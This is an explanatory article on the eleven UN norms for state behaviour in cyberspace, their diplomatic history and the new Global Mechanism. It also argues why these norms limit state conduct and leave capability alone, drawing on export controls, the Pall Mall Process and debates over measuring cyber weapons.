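# United Nations cyber norms: limiting what states do because what they can do is hard to measure

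## How the United Nations came to write norms for state hacking

The United Nations cyber norms are eleven standards for what governments should and should not do to one another's computer systems. Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the list in 2015, and the UN's member states have reaffirmed it several times since. The norms are voluntary and apply only to conduct, so a state can accept all eleven and still build whatever hacking tools it likes. A common explanation for this focus on conduct is that a limit on cyber capability (what a state could do to computer systems, given its tools, skills, access and knowledge of targets) would need a unit of measurement, and none exists.

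### State cyber operations

A state cyber operation is something a government's hackers, or people acting for them, do to computers or networks abroad without the owner's consent. Most begin when an intruder breaks in by stealing a password, fooling an employee with a false email or exploiting a software flaw, and then explores the network. The type of operation depends on what the intruder does next.

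- **Espionage** is the copying of information. The systems keep running, and the victim may not notice for years.
- **Disruption** stops a system from working for a time. The crudest method needs no break-in at all: in a denial-of-service attack, thousands of computers send a website so much traffic that ordinary users cannot reach it. When the traffic stops, the service comes back.
- **Destruction** does lasting harm. "Wiper" programs erase the data on the machines they infect, and an intruder who reaches the controls of a factory or power station may be able to break physical equipment.

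Espionage and sabotage are hard to tell apart in practice, because the access a spy gains to an electricity company's network can also be used to sabotage it. Engineers who find an intruder often cannot tell which he intended, and they cannot easily tell who sent him. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is responsible, is slow, and some governments act through criminals or contractors whom they can disown.

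UN diplomats write "ICT" (information and communications technologies) where most people write "cyber". They use "critical infrastructure" to mean systems whose failure would interrupt essential services, such as power, water or hospital care. Each state decides which of its own systems qualify.

States also use networks to spread propaganda and forgeries abroad. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), governments listed covert information campaigns as a threat, alongside wipers and denial-of-service attacks. One of the first things governments argued about was whether to class such campaigns with sabotage.

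### Russia's proposal and the Western reply

In 1998 Russia submitted a draft resolution on information security to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In 2000 it proposed principles, as the basis for a treaty or a code of conduct, that would have outlawed "information weapons". UNIDIR's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the initiative to Russian worry about American military superiority. The 1991 Gulf War had shown what advanced information technology could do for an army, and Western strategy increasingly emphasized information warfare.

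Western states distrusted the whole approach. The Russian draft covered information itself as well as the machines that carry it, which raised questions about free expression. It gave governments the central role and left out the companies and technical bodies that run most of the internet. A debate in a disarmament committee would also have invited public scrutiny of advanced capabilities, which, according to UNIDIR, no state with a technologically sophisticated military was willing to accept. According to The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017), a commentary that dates Russia's treaty proposal to 1999, Washington saw an effort to limit American capabilities and regarded a broad treaty as unverifiable and deceptive.

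After several attempts to move the subject to other committees failed, Russia suggested a smaller step, a study by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, governments nominate a small number of experts, who meet in private for a couple of years and issue a report if they all agree on one. Formally, the experts advise the UN Secretary-General and do not negotiate for their countries, so joining a group carried little risk for a government that did not want a treaty.

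### From the first failure to the list of 2015

The first group, drawn from 15 states, met in 2004 and 2005 and could not agree on a report. Conditions were better when the second group began work in 2009. A new American administration wanted to "reset" relations with Russia, and disruptive cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and on Georgia soon after had made the subject hard to dismiss. In a short report in 2010, the group's members acknowledged that the threat could come from states as well as from criminals and terrorists. They also warned that governments without a shared understanding of the rules might misread one another in a crisis.

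In 2013 the third group agreed that existing international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with ICTs, and that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. It left open how the law applies, including when a cyberattack justifies armed self-defence, and that question is still unresolved. UNIDIR observes that a divisive argument about an arms race in information weapons thus became a more productive one about how states should behave, though nobody had planned this.

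The fourth group, enlarged to 20 states, finished in June 2015. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) its members set out the eleven norms, lettered (a) to (k). They did not sort them, but the sorting is easy enough. Five are about restraint:

- (b) When an incident occurs, consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution.
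- (c) Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs.
- (e) Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.
- (f) Do not conduct or knowingly support operations, contrary to international law, that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public.
- (k) Do not harm the systems of another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, and do not use your own teams for malicious activity abroad.

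The other six are about cooperation or protection:

- (a) Work with other states on measures that make ICTs more stable and secure.
- (d) Exchange information, assist one another and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs.
- (g) Protect your own critical infrastructure.
- (h) Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from your territory.
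- (i) Take steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden harmful functions.
- (j) Encourage the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities, and share the remedies.

Of the eleven norms, only (f) and (k) put any target off limits to a state's own hackers. Norm (c) deals with what a state tolerates from others, and (b) is mostly advice to victims not to jump to conclusions. Much of the rest covers good security practice and mutual aid. None of the eleven mentions espionage.

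The norms are voluntary, meaning that they are political commitments and that breaking one is not in itself a breach of law. The experts also wrote that the norms do not seek to limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. Existing legal obligations still bind states, and some of the norms repeat them. The list adds a public standard by which governments can judge one another's activities. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the report, and the General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus.

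The idea of a treaty still had support. In the same report, the experts noted but did not endorse an international code of conduct for information security that China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed.

### Two tracks

The fifth group had 25 members and broke down in 2017. The United States and its partners wanted to spell out how the law of armed conflict and the right of self-defence apply to cyber operations, and China, Russia and their allies were reluctant. The members also disagreed about how the talks should continue. Some observers concluded that a panel of government experts was the wrong place to argue about law.

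A contest over forums followed. In December 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies with overlapping jobs. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group (OEWG), in which every member state could take part, and the United States sponsored a sixth expert group. Mráz and Filipová (2026) report in *Regular Institutional Dialogue* that the vote was 119 to 46 with 14 abstentions for the working group, and 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions for the expert group. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 of them, about a third, must have voted for both.

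Each body agreed on a report in 2021, and the expert group's included guidance on how to implement the norms. The General Assembly had already voted to create a second working group that would run until 2025.

The rivalry resumed in 2022. France led a resolution for a "Programme of Action", a permanent platform meant chiefly to put the existing norms into practice. The resolution passed by 156 votes to 7. On the same day, a Russian-led resolution calling on states to work out all such proposals by consensus inside the working group passed by 112 to 52. Small delegations in particular did not want to staff two parallel processes again, and over the next two years most governments came to support a single permanent body.

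### What consensus did to the final report

On 11 July 2025 the second working group adopted its final report by consensus. In principle, consensus means that a text passes when no state objects. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the UN almost always treats it as unanimity, so one government can block a text that all the others support. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, which allowed each camp to win approval for its own forum in 2018 and again in 2022, but any agreement inside those forums needed the support of both camps.

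The final report went through three revisions and became much shorter. According to the Stimson Center, some states wanted references to a new treaty removed, and in exchange negotiators dropped a reference to a Red Cross resolution that many governments considered a good foundation for work on the law. The Stimson Center also lists the reaffirmation that existing law applies among the losses, though the adopted text contains wording to that effect. The first draft would have adopted a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, but the final report left the checklist for further discussion.

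In return, as Meyer points out, governments got a text that every member state supports, so none of them can say they were outvoted.

### The Global Mechanism

The main result of the 2025 report is a permanent forum, which the General Assembly established that December. Diplomats call it the Global Mechanism. Its full title is 25 words long because it combines a French suggestion with a Russian one, according to the Stimson Center.

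The Mechanism takes over everything the earlier bodies agreed. Diplomats call these agreements the framework of responsible state behaviour, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Introduction*, divide it into five pillars: the norms, a shared picture of the threats, the position that international law applies, measures to build confidence between governments (such as a directory of whom to call in a crisis), and help for states that lack skills or equipment.

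The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold one week of plenary meetings and one week of meetings in two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building capacity. A review conference in the fifth year can change how the Mechanism works but not decide whether it continues. The thematic groups are informal and can draft recommendations, but only the plenary can adopt them. All decisions require consensus. Global Partners Digital (2025), an advocacy group, called the structure sprawling and duplicative and warned that it could collapse as a result.

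Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the first plenary, held in New York on 20–24 July 2026. UNIDIR's summary of the week, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, records that delegates adopted the agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. They raised many threats, including ransomware, damage to undersea cables and attackers' use of AI. They also argued about procedure. López had named Australia and Egypt to run the first thematic group and Malaysia and the Netherlands to run the second, but Nicaragua, Venezuela and others held that all member states should make such appointments.

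Access for outsiders was more contentious. Any single state can keep a company, university or campaign group out of the plenary without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, many of them organisations that run networks or study attacks. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

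### Implementation or new law

Governments still disagree about what the Mechanism is for. One camp, in which Mráz and Filipová place France, Switzerland and Canada, thinks states have enough rules and should now carry them out by reporting on what they have done, comparing methods and helping states with fewer resources. The other camp wants the forum to keep making rules, including legally binding ones. Russia, Iran and Pakistan argued for this from the second working group's first session, and the Stimson Center also names Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela among the states seeking a new treaty.

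The dispute over a treaty depends on an older dispute about whether existing law covers cyber operations. If the law of armed conflict and human rights law already do, a treaty is mostly unnecessary, and negotiating one could reopen points that states settled in 2013. If they do not, there is a gap that voluntary norms cannot fill. States that press for a treaty therefore also tend to resist detailed work on how current law applies.

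Many governments belong to neither camp. India, which raised the possibility of binding obligations early on, joined Britain and South Africa in saying that states need not choose between implementing existing norms and writing new rules. Japan and the Arab Group wanted to review how the existing norms and law were working before deciding whether anything was missing. In the 2025 report, all states accepted that implementation and work on new rules could go on at the same time.

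Because decisions require consensus, each camp can block what the other wants most, so that is less of a compromise than it sounds. Many countries had asked for a thematic group on international law, for example, but the proposal failed because opponents of a treaty feared the group would be used to draft one. States have been free to add norms since 2015 but have added none to the original eleven.

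## Limits on conduct and limits on capability

A conduct norm is a shared expectation about which operations states carry out or tolerate, whatever tools they hold. A capability limit is a rule on what a state may develop, hold or transfer, whether or not anyone uses it. A state can therefore break a capability limit without interfering with anyone else's computers. For example, a government that writes a forbidden program and never uses it has broken a capability limit, but not a conduct norm against attacking hospitals.

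Whether a limit is legally binding is separate from whether it covers conduct or capability. The UN norms are voluntary and cover conduct. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons also covers conduct, but it is a binding treaty. Some governments limit capability through voluntary export control agreements. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the best-known arms control treaties, those on nuclear weapons, are binding and also limit capability.

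Writers use "arms control" to mean different things. Dahinden (2022), in *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, reserves it for limits on weapons and military capabilities, and contrasts it with rules for how to fight. Futter (2020), in *What does cyber arms control look like?*, includes any measure that makes war less likely or less damaging, even tacit self-restraint. The UN norms therefore count as arms control only under Futter's definition.

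### What an outsider would have to see

A rule can apply at any of five points in the life of a hacking tool. The table gives a hypothetical rule for each point, all meant to protect power grids.

| Stage | Example of a rule | What an outsider would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | Do not write software for damaging power grids | The work of a state's programmers, and what they intend the software to do |
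| Holding | Keep no such software | Every machine or storage device that could contain a copy |
| Transferring | Do not sell or give it to certain buyers | Deals and deliveries, including private ones, and who ends up with the software |
| Placing | Do not install it in another country's grid | The inside of the grid's computers, and who put the software there |
| Using | Do not cut off another country's power | Whether the power failed, whether an intruder caused it, and for whom the intruder worked |

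Rules on developing and holding cyber weapons are the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to look inside a state's most secret agencies and could never be sure of having seen everything. The inspector would also have to judge purpose, since a firm that tests its clients' defences writes much the same software as a criminal. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* draws a parallel with the treaty on biological weapons, which forbids research aimed at weapons but allows research for protection. The laboratory work for the two can be nearly identical, and existing inspection methods cannot establish what the scientists intend.

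A transfer of a cyber tool has at least two parties, and a legal sale usually leaves a licence or an invoice. When an attacker places or uses a tool, much of the evidence is on the victim's machines, so investigators can examine it without the attacker's permission.

Such evidence can reveal a breach but cannot prove compliance, because a network with a well-hidden implant (software that an intruder leaves there for later use) looks the same as one without. In practice, governments have to presume that others are complying until they find evidence of a breach. This works better for a rule against using implants than for a rule against placing them, because the effects of use, such as a blackout, are hard to miss.

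### One attack on a power grid

No UN norm prohibits a government from writing software that could black out a neighbour's capital by opening the circuit breakers in electrical substations. Nor does any norm cover keeping the finished program on a government server, perhaps for years. The UN General Assembly's 2015 report notes that a number of states are developing ICT capabilities for military purposes, without calling for them to stop.

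Russia proposed a limit at this stage in amendments it submitted to the second working group in 2022. It asked states to reaffirm that they would abandon the "militarization" of ICTs and the creation of new ones designed to harm other countries' infrastructure. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) lists this among dozens of proposals for new norms, none of which won consensus.

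The programmers still need a way into the grid company's network, so their agency pays a foreign broker for a flaw in the company's remote-access software that the software's maker does not know about. Several rules now apply, most of them to the seller's side, and none flatly forbids a government to buy such a flaw. Under norm (i), the broker's home state should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and under norm (j), states should encourage people who find flaws to report them. The broker may also need an export licence, depending on its country and what it is selling.

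Next, the agency's hackers use the flaw to enter the network and install the program, without interrupting the power supply. Whether this step alone breaches norm (f), on critical infrastructure, depends on how one reads its wording.

Months later the hackers trigger the program and the capital loses power. If the operation violates international law, norm (f) now plainly applies. This is the first step at which the attacking government clearly acts against any of the eleven norms.

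The program can also copy itself, and it spreads to a third country, where it shuts down a hospital's computers. That country can ask other states for help under norm (h) and ask the attacker's government to curb the activity. The country's engineers can also recover and study the code, as can anyone else whose machines were infected. By using the program, the attacker has given it to people it didn't choose, and export controls can't prevent this because there is no seller.

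### Poison gas and satellite debris

Other rules have restricted how states use weapons without banning the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production or possession. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, which in effect made it a ban on first use. During the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large chemical arsenals but did not use them on the battlefield. Dahinden thinks fear of retaliation restrained them at least as much as the law did. If so, the arsenals that the Protocol allowed helped to prevent violations of it.

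Dahinden proposes the same arrangement for cyber operations, a ban on first use that lets states keep their capabilities. A state under attack could respond through computer networks and would have less reason to respond with bombs. States could also keep learning about defence by practising offence. Dahinden concedes that negotiators would struggle to define first use, since not every use of harmful code should count.

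Cyber operations are also harder to attribute than gas attacks, in which soldiers usually know which army fired the shells. A government that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation, so the threat that supported the Protocol would be weaker against cyber operations.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 then banned the possession of biological and chemical weapons respectively, and the chemical treaty provided for inspections. A rule on conduct can therefore precede a limit on capability by decades. However, chemical inspectors can visit factories and stockpiles, whereas cyber capabilities are hard to measure.

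The second comparison comes from space. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. More than thirty countries have since made the same pledge, and in December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to do so, with Russia and China voting against. A state that has made the pledge may still build and keep these missiles, and the wording does not cover firing one in a war.

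The pledge rules out a single act that is almost impossible to hide. When Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test in November 2021, the impact produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground. Several countries and some private companies can track such pieces. The pledge also restrains capability a little, because a weapon is harder to perfect and trust if nobody may test it against a real target.

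Limits on conduct are easier to verify than limits on capability only when the conduct leaves traces that others can see. A state can test a hacking tool on a copy of a substation in a closed laboratory, where outsiders would see nothing. A ban on such tests would limit conduct, but checking it would take the same access to secret buildings as checking a ban on development.

### Norms (i) and (j)

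Norm (i) is one of two norms, out of eleven, that look more like capability limits than the rest. Its part about the spread of malicious tools is a rule on transfer. The sixth expert group's guidance, which the United Nations published in 2021, also refers to preventing the "development" of such tools.

The measures it suggests are more modest. A state can consider steps at home such as making suppliers build security into their products, protecting personal data, or prohibiting hidden functions like a secret way into a product. None involves a government declaring or reducing its own stock of tools. The scope also depends heavily on the word "malicious", which few governments would apply to their own software.

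During the second working group, China wanted all countries to commit explicitly to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology. Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland made a narrower proposal, that guidance under norm (i) should encourage national measures against the spread of commercial hacking tools. The UN General Assembly's 2025 report records a similar proposal that states take steps to ensure that the "development, facilitation, dissemination, purchase, transfer, export or use" of such tools is consistent with international law.

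That list covers nearly every stage of a tool's life, but the test at each stage is whether the activity is lawful, and no type or quantity of tool is banned. The report also warns that measures against the market should not keep states, especially developing countries, from obtaining tools for lawful purposes. States with small budgets have a reason to insist on this, since a strict limit on sales would do more harm to states that buy their tools than to those that write their own.

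Norm (j), on reporting software flaws, could reduce capability without anyone having to measure it. Once the maker learns of a flaw and customers install the repair, the flaw is useless to every intruder, including spies and criminals whom nobody has identified. But the norm only asks states to encourage reporting, so an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret does not clearly breach it.

The 2021 guidance suggests that states consider policies for deciding what to do with vulnerabilities and for curbing their commercial distribution. In 2025 states noted with concern that the market in vulnerabilities was growing, but added no guidance under norm (j).

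### Controls on the trade in hacking tools

Outside the UN, two groups of governments have tried to regulate transfers more directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of items, and each government then decides which exports to license.

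In 2013, after revelations that repressive governments were using surveillance products from European firms, Britain and France proposed an entry on intrusion software, and members added it to the lists. According to the Stimson Center, the entry covers components that generate, install or control intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters wanted to restrict producers without also restricting victims who carry infected devices.

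This was a capability limit in the strict sense. When the United States moved to apply it in 2015, security specialists objected that its vague wording would cover programs they used to test their clients' defences. They also feared that it would obstruct researchers who report flaws across borders. In 2016 and 2017 members agreed on exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. These exemptions depend on what the user intends, so the rule is no longer purely a limit on capability.

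Wassenaar members have since had difficulty adding new controls. They decide by consensus, and American officials say that Russia has blocked new entries, for example on quantum technology. Switzerland proposed controls on another surveillance tool in early 2024, but experts doubted that such a divided membership would accept them. China and Israel are not members, although Israeli law adopts all the Wassenaar controls. The consensus rule also protects existing entries, because removing them would require every member's agreement.

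The Stimson Center concludes from this record that rules on behaviour and outcomes will hold up better as technology changes than rules on the technology itself. Futter reaches a similar view for different reasons, arguing that cyber weapons are so varied, specialised and secret that it may be more productive to declare certain targets or actions off limits.

The Pall Mall Process follows much of that advice. Britain and France launched it in London in February 2024 to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools and services, from phone spyware to software flaws. Its founding declaration, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), accepts that people may develop and use such tools legitimately. The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended a second conference in Paris in April 2025. The conference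 produced a voluntary code for governments, which the UK government says more than 27 countries support.

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) applies at nearly every stage. Among other things, governments that support the code say they will work towards

- licensing exports only to a specific user and for a defined lawful purpose;
- settling which bodies in their country may buy, hold, sell or use these tools;
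- excluding irresponsible suppliers from government contracts;
- setting up a process for deciding what to do with flaws they discover;
- discouraging former government hackers from putting their skills to irresponsible use.

The second item is a rare mention of holding in an international text, but each government draws up its own list of permitted holders. The last treats a person's skill as a capability that can spread, which an export list of software would not cover. The code is still a conduct norm with some controls on transfer, because its central concept is "irresponsible use", which it defines by the threat the use poses, the safeguards around it and its legality.

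Guidelines for commercial hacking companies followed on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 governments adopted them. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) lists the United States among the backers and reports that human rights groups think the guidelines fall short.

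So far there is little sign that the code for governments has had an effect. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from an industry coalition, describes a study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that had signed up. Spyware companies were still present or had technical infrastructure in seven of those countries, including the United States, France and Germany. Their presence is weaker evidence against the code than it sounds, because the code allows a legitimate trade and a company's presence does not show that anyone has misused its products.

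The Record reported a more basic complaint, that the companies taking part are not the ones causing concern. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who attended the Paris conference, also pointed out that the same rules cannot fit both spyware vendors and the brokers who sell software flaws.

### Implants in a foreign grid

A dormant implant in another country's power grid is the hardest case to classify. If the test is whether a state can break the rule without touching other people's computers, planting one is clearly an act, because someone has to enter the grid company's network and change what runs there. Similarly, a mine in a navy's own depot is only a possession, but a navy that lays one in a foreign harbour has done something to that country, even if no ship ever touches it.

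On the other hand, an implant does the public no harm until someone triggers it. The attacker has gained the option of doing harm later, much as if it had moved a missile within range, so a government that tries to count its rival's implants is estimating what the rival could do. As with a rule on what states may hold, a search that found nothing would be little evidence that nothing was there.

Both descriptions are accurate. Installing the implant is an act, and leaving it in place for years is a way of holding a capability on someone else's property. But who can inspect the implant matters more for designing a rule, and on that ground placing it belongs with conduct. The grid company can search its own computers and publish what it finds, while nobody outside the attacking government can do the same with a program on that government's server.

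Rules that depend on an intruder's purpose are harder to apply. A ban on implants "for sabotage" would require investigators to establish whether the intruder meant to do damage or only to spy. A ban on all implants in power grids would be much easier to apply, but it would also outlaw espionage there.

The closest agreed wording is in the 2021 guidance on norm (i). It suggests states consider prohibiting hidden functions, and the exploitation of flaws in products, where these may compromise the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems, including in critical infrastructure. Espionage violates confidentiality, so the passage, read literally, covers it too. But the passage appears among national measures for securing the supply chain, and it does not say a government should apply the prohibition to its own hackers abroad.

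Russia and China have both proposed wording that would come closer to covering implants. A 2022 Russian text said that states should not exploit technical advantages to undermine the "security and integrity" of another state's critical infrastructure, which an implant does as soon as it is installed. A 2021 Chinese paper opposed stealing important data from such infrastructure, as well as impairing it. Neither proposal won consensus, so a government that finds an implant in its power grid has to base any complaint under the norms mainly on norm (f), which refers to damage and impaired services.

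## Does the lack of a measure explain the choice of conduct norms?

A government can keep a program for blacking out a neighbour's capital without breaching any of the eleven norms. The usual explanation, that cyber capability has no unit of measurement, has four steps:

1. A numerical limit on weapons needs a unit that tracks military effect, so that two states with the same number are about equally dangerous.
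2. Cyber capability has no such unit, because states can copy and remake their tools and because a tool's effect depends on its target.
3. Other states can judge conduct without such a unit.
4. States should therefore limit conduct.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that an arms treaty works only if each side has a basic idea of the other's strength. Inspectors can count warheads or weigh stocks of poison gas, but cyber weapons have no comparable unit. A state that deletes a program can write it again, and some tools work only against one particular system, and only for an attacker who has access to it.

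Borghard and Lonergan conclude that rivals should try confidence-building measures, which they call a step short of arms control. They do not recommend conduct norms. Some of their objections to cyber arms control would remain even with a perfect unit of measurement. Cyber techniques change so quickly that a treaty might be out of date by the time states signed it, whereas nuclear weapons took years to develop, often in view of the other side. Borghard and Lonergan also doubt that states could monitor or enforce a cyber treaty.

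### A cap of 100 exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Suppose state A holds 500 exploits, nearly all for phones and office software, and has no access to any foreign power grid. State B holds only 20, but its hackers have spent a year inside the control network of a grid that supplies a million homes. The two states sign a treaty that allows each 100 exploits.

| | State A | State B |
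|---|---|---|
| Exploits before the treaty | 500 | 20 |
| Exploits it must delete | 400 | 0 |
| Exploits after the treaty | 100 | 20 |
| Homes it could black out tomorrow, before the treaty | 0 | 1 million |
| Homes it could black out tomorrow, after the treaty | 0 | 1 million |

Under the treaty, the state that could not cause a blackout must give up 400 exploits. State B, which could cause one, gives up none and may even acquire 80 more. Lowering the cap would not help much, because B could comply with a limit of one by keeping the exploit that works on the grid.

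The two sides would also disagree about what counts as one weapon. Reinhold and Reuter (2021), computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, note that attackers often build their tools from interchangeable parts, such as an exploit that gets them in and a payload that does the damage. If B has 20 exploits and 10 payloads, and every payload fits every exploit, then counting components gives 30, far below the cap of 100, but counting possible tools gives 200, twice the cap.

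If negotiators weighted each exploit by the harm it could do, the weight would depend on the victim, because an exploit fails if the target has repaired the flaw. The grid company could cut B's total by installing an update. B would also have to reveal its access to the grid before anyone could score it, and the company would then remove the hackers. Nuclear warheads don't have this problem, because they are just as dangerous after the other side has counted them.

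Which of the two states is more dangerous also depends on the time frame. B is the greater threat tomorrow, but A presumably employs more hackers, and in two years they might be inside several grids. Borghard and Lonergan think the skill of a state's hackers may be easier to assess than its arsenal, though in terms of quality rather than quantity. They doubt that a treaty could limit skill, partly because people outside government have it too.

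### Limits that need no unit

Negotiators have used crude units before. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. Both sides could accept the error because every strategic warhead is enormously destructive. An exploit might do anything from nothing to blacking out a region, so counting exploits gives very little information about their military effect. Requiring a unit to track military effect is therefore too strict as a general rule, but exploits would not meet even a looser requirement.

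But a numerical ceiling is only one kind of capability limit. A total ban requires no unit for comparing arsenals, because both sides end up with none of the banned weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, but the two countries did not have to work out how many Soviet missiles equalled an American one. They did have to measure range to determine which missiles the treaty covered.

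Rules on arms transfers also don't need a numerical limit. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a government must assess each export of conventional arms and refuse it if, for example, the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. The treaty lists the weapons it covers but doesn't limit how many a country may sell or own. According to the Stimson Center, 113 states had joined by early 2024.

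*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) proposes a way to shrink stockpiles of software flaws, also without an agreed measure of strength. States would use cryptography to find flaws that more than one of them holds, without revealing their stockpiles. They could then report those flaws to the software's makers. A state gives up less by reporting a flaw that its rival also knows, because the rival could use the same flaw against it.

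If A and B had 15 flaws in common, reporting them would leave A with 485 and B with 5, and nobody would have to decide how dangerous each flaw was. But the method would not remove B's hackers from the grid, and either state could leave its best exploits out of the comparison.

### Defining a cyber weapon

A ban still needs a definition of what it covers. In *International Security in Cyberspace*, Ford (2020), then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, calls writing one all but impossible. A broad definition would outlaw technology that civilians and scientists need, while a narrow one would miss whole categories of weapon. Ford thinks a single definition could easily do both.

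Reinhold and Reuter tried to write a usable definition. Most earlier ones relied on the attacker's intentions or the damage done, so nobody could apply them with confidence before an attack. Reinhold and Reuter instead use 16 technical features that an official could check beforehand, including whether the makers tailored the code to a particular target, whether operators can steer it, and whether it has a "kill switch" that stops it from spreading. The official answers "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown" for each.

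They group the answers under seven headings:

- how the program spreads;
- how far it acts without human direction;
- how well its operators can control it;
- what supporting infrastructure it needs;
- how good its means of entry are;
- what its payload does directly;
- what it might do unintentionally.

The official then makes an overall judgement. Reinhold and Reuter tested the method on published analyses of three programs, and two of them, Stuxnet and Triton, qualified as weapons. Stuxnet, which analysts discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Triton, which investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, could disable the system that shuts the plant down safely in an emergency. Emotet, a criminal program whose operators sold access to the computers it infected, did not qualify, although American officials ranked it among the most costly and destructive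 malware affecting governments and businesses.

Reinhold and Reuter presume that NotPetya would not qualify either. The program spread worldwide in 2017, and a U.S. government speech in October 2020 called it "incredibly destructive". It falls outside the definition because its makers did not aim it at one carefully chosen system or build in ways to control it.

A ban that followed these results would cover a program that checks it has reached the right factory before doing any damage, but exempt one that damages whatever it reaches. States would then have a reason to build the more indiscriminate kind.

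Reinhold and Reuter designed their method for a more modest use, export licensing. A company that wants a licence has to give officials documents and samples of its code, but a secret government programme has no such reason to cooperate. The method also produces no score and is not meant for comparing tools, and Reinhold and Reuter leave numerical weights to future research. Their work shows that officials could classify some tools before anyone uses them, which is more than Ford allows, but it does not provide a unit of measurement for a treaty.

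### Scores for whole countries

Researchers do publish rankings of national cyber power. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries in its 2022 National Cyber Power Index. The index combined evidence of each government's intentions and capabilities across objectives that include surveillance, defence and attack. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, made a more qualitative comparison of 15 countries in 2021, sorting them into three tiers with the United States alone in the top tier.

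Neither ranking would work as the basis for a limit. Both rely mainly on public information, while the exploits and access that matter most in an attack are secret. Both also combine defence and offence in one score, so a country can raise its score by protecting its hospitals better, and a ceiling would discourage that protection. A government required to lower its score would also not know which program to delete.

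Intelligence agencies make estimates that are closer to what a treaty would need. Ford quotes a 2019 American assessment that China could disrupt a gas pipeline in the United States for days to weeks, and that Russia could disrupt an electricity distribution network for at least a few hours.

These estimates express cyber capability in an ordinary unit, time, so it is too strong to say that no unit exists. But there is no measurement that both sides could check and accept. The American figures rest on secret intelligence, and Russia or China could deny them. The figures would also change whenever a pipeline company improved its defences, even if the attacker's forces stayed the same.

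### Conduct also needs a threshold

Rules on conduct also involve measurement. Few people would treat a hack that cuts power to 400 homes for ten minutes like one that blacks out a capital city for two days, so a rule has to specify roughly how much harm is too much. The same difficulty arises in international law, where the UN Charter prohibits the use of force. Reinhold and Reuter note that lawyers usually take this to mean severe damage to objects or people, and Ford points out that only some hostile cyber activity meets that threshold.

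These measurements are much easier to make. The power company already records how many customers lost electricity and for how long. Investigators are measuring something that has happened, whereas anyone assessing an arsenal has to predict what it would do to a target that may have changed by the time of an attack. Investigators also don't need to compare the attacker's forces with anyone else's. A threshold can stay vague for a while, since a two-day blackout would exceed almost any limit. But a careful attacker can exploit a vague threshold by keeping each operation small enough that whether it crossed the threshold is open to dispute.

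Measuring the damage from a cyberattack does not show who caused it. Ford writes that cyberattacks give little visible warning, which makes it harder to attribute them and to verify that states are complying with norms of behaviour. Ford lists this as an obstacle to arms control and goes on to praise voluntary norms, but it is just as much an obstacle to those norms.

Borghard and Lonergan direct their points about enforcement at treaties, but all of them apply to conduct norms too. A victim has to persuade other governments that a breach took place, and those governments may lack the means to check. The victim may discover the breach long afterwards, when a response has less deterrent effect. If the damage was only to data, the victim may struggle to find a proportionate response outside cyberspace.

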